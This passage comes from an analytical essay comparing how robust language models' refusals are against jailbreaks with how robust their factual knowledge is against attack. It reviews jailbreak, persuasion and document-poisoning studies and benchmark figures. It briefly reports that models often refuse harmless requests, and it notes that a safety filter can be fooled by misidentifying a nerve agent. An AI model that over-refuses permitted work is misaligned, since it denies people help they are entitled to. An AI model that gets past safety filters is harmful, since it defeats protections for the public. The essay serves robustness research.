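The template attack succeeded almost every time on all three models, but it took nearly three times as much compute on the largest as on the smallest. As in the experiments by Howe and colleagues, part of the increase arises because each query to a larger model takes more compute. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, which accounts for most of the twentyfold difference in compute for the gradient search. A matched comparison largely avoids this problem, because the experimenters attack knowledge and behaviour in the same model.

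The effort an attack needs can't always be measured exactly. For one version of the model Tulu 3, two of the three attacks never reached 50% within ten steps, so Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the effort required as infinite. It is safer to say that it exceeds what they tried. They also found that the effort varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm within one model, so the choice of requests could change the result of a matched comparison. They did not attack factual answers, so their study has no equivalent figures for knowledge.

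### What is hard to match

A model may be more confident about some answers than others before an attack begins. Suppose an attack divides the odds of the right response by 1,000. A response that starts at a probability of 99.99% falls to about 91%, while one that starts at 99% falls to about 9%. If the model is surer of common facts than of its refusals, the same attack will reduce the probability of refusal far more.

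Experimenters could choose facts and requests for which the model starts out equally confident. But if post-training leaves refusals less certain than facts, matching on confidence would hide one of the weaknesses the comparison is supposed to find. It would be best to report the results both with and without matching.

The length of the output an attacker must force also matters. Making a model name the wrong capital requires changing only one word of its answer, whereas harmful instructions may run to several pages, though forcing the opening of a harmful reply is often enough. One solution is to have the model answer with a single word in both halves of the comparison, "true" or "false" for a claim and "help" or "refuse" for a request. This makes the outputs equal in length, but a model that answers "refuse" might still help when someone actually makes the request.

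In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which Shida and colleagues summarise. Each raises a further difficulty for this comparison. One explanation is that models have competing objectives. Developers train them to be both helpful and safe, so an attacker can try to make helpfulness outweigh safety. But someone who sincerely asks for a fact wants the true answer, so helpfulness doesn't conflict with accuracy. To create a similar conflict, the experimenters could use questions on which the user holds a false belief and wants the model to agree.

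The other explanation is that models get far more training data for their abilities than for their safety rules. Experimenters who want to know how reliable a finished model is should test it as it is, without equalising the data. To find out whether rules of conduct are harder to instil than facts, they need to control for the amount of training. They could invent some facts, teach them in post-training with as many examples as they use to teach refusals, and then attack both the facts and the refusals.

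Developers can also introduce safety much earlier, during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining (2025)* pretrained models on sensitive web text that had been rewritten to keep the facts but put them in a more responsible context. Attacks succeeded much less often against these base models than against ones with standard pretraining. Refusals learned from a small set of examples may therefore be a poor guide to how robust safe behaviour could be.

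However, a difference in data would not by itself establish the cause. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) cautions against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient to produce an effect with one that is necessary for it. A small safety dataset may be sufficient to make refusals fragile, but attacks also make models answer questions wrongly about facts they learned from vast amounts of text.

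The choice of facts can also change the result. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought (2025)* reports an attack that put false information in the documents a model was given to answer from. The attack worked less well on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine, than on RealTime QA, which asks about recent news. A model may have learned the answer to a common question in training, but it has to rely on the documents for later news. Using only one of these collections could therefore make knowledge look stronger or weaker.

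The attackers' skill may be the hardest thing to match. People have spent years looking for jailbreaks, while far fewer try to make a model get chemistry wrong. A search method designed for jailbreaks may therefore work badly on facts, as one did when Liang and colleagues tried it on exam questions. Giving both attackers the same number of queries doesn't correct for this, because one starts with much better tools. The experimenters could hire two equally skilled teams, one to attack knowledge and one to attack behaviour, and give both the same time to develop a method without using published jailbreaks.

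### Evidence from existing tests

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that seem to show the contrast between natural shift and attack. The researchers ran 46 tests on 121 language models and measured how much each model's performance varied across the categories within a test. The gap between the best and worst categories averaged 47.0 points for jailbreaks and 13.6 points for natural shifts, such as rewriting a film review in the style of Shakespeare. They conclude that safety training acts like overfitting to familiar risks.

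These two figures are hard to compare directly because the natural-shift test uses a language task without an attacker, while the jailbreak test uses harmful requests with one. Two other figures from the same study help to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the attacker.

| | No attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 13.6 | 35.8 |
| Harmful requests | 16.8 | 47.0 |

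Most of the difference appears only when there is an attacker. The gap for harmful requests is only 3.2 points wider than for language tasks when there is no attacker, but 11.2 points wider when there is one. This still gives some support to the conclusion that behaviour is less robust, as does the 41.1-point gap on harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, which were tested without an attacker.

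But the table is not a matched comparison. The gap between a model's best and worst categories does not measure a drop from its ordinary score, and a model that failed 95% of jailbreaks in every category would have a gap of zero. The tests also use different categories and attacks, and the language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, require little factual knowledge.

However, 13 of the 20 models with the best overall results scored higher against jailbreaks than on the attacked language tasks. Claude 4.5, for instance, scored 98.5 against jailbreaks and 61.6 on the language tasks. The filters that commercial services add, which Deniz and colleagues left on, could explain part of this difference. The language tasks may also be harder for the models even without an attack.

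Post-training can affect the robustness of both knowledge and refusal. When developers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its score on language tasks under attack fell from 56.9 to 2.6. A difference in how well knowledge and refusal withstand attack therefore can't be explained simply by the difference between pretraining and post-training.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, come closer to a matched test. They gave nine models multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and about safety. When a model answered correctly, they sent it three messages claiming that a particular wrong answer was right, and asked the question again after each one. Some messages only repeated the claim, while others added an argument, an appeal to authority or an emotional plea. The format, number of messages and kinds of persuasion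 were the same for the academic and safety questions.

| Model | Knowledge: correct at first | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Safety: correct at first | Safety: correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.85% | 51.08% | 85.17% | 12.47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.08% | 71.28% | 75.21% | 24.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.38% | 96.65% | 72.03% | 94.16% |
| Average of nine models | 38.85% | 79.31% | 70.36% | 52.15% |

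All nine models abandoned a larger share of their correct answers to knowledge questions than to safety questions, the opposite of what one would expect from Shida and colleagues. The difference is very small for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the persuasion was strong enough to change almost every answer.

However, the knowledge questions were much harder. A model that gets only 39% of them right probably guessed some of those answers, and a guess is easy to abandon. The safety questions also asked the model to choose the safe option from a list, which differs from refusing someone who wants help. And the persuasion was written in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a search aimed at each model would find.

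The models were also harder to correct on safety. When their first answer was wrong and the messages gave the right one, they accepted it 93.23% of the time for knowledge but only 54.20% for safety. So they may simply have been less likely to change their answers about safety, whether those answers were right or wrong.

Tan and colleagues could adjust for some of these problems with the data they already have. They recorded each model's confidence in its first answer, so they could compare knowledge and safety questions that a model answered with equal confidence. If the safety answers were still more robust, the difficulty of the knowledge questions would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

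### The case for unequal standards

Even if knowledge and behaviour were equally fragile, there would be good reasons to test behaviour more severely. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants the right answer and has no reason to try a thousand phrasings until the model gets it wrong, but someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to keep rephrasing until the model complies. A refusal is of little use if it works only on people who don't try to get around it.

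The harm from a failure can also spread differently. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes a model get a certain fact wrong, and one in a million makes it give instructions for a weapon. If a million people each ask about the fact in their own words, about one will get a wrong answer. But an attacker who finds the second phrasing can reuse it, and can publish either the phrasing or the instructions.

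A model should also change its beliefs when given good evidence, so its resistance to misleading arguments is of little use if it also rejects valid corrections. After Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist misleading arguments, it abandoned just 6.57% of its correct answers to knowledge questions, but the share of valid corrections it accepted fell from 98.74% to 14.35%.

These are good reasons to demand more of refusals, and a developer deciding whether to release a model should test its refusals against determined attackers. But these reasons are not evidence that refusals generalise worse than knowledge. Engineers are right to test a bridge with heavier loads than a bookshelf. If the bridge collapses under twenty tonnes, they should close it, but since the bookshelf would also have collapsed under that load, they can't conclude that the bridge's builders were less competent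 than the carpenter.

Attackers sometimes target a model's knowledge as well as its behaviour. Companies use language models to check claims and answer questions using web pages, where anyone can plant false information. Some safety filters also depend on knowledge, since a program that blocks dangerous chemistry has to recognise it. An attacker can get past such a filter by making it mistake a nerve agent for a pesticide.
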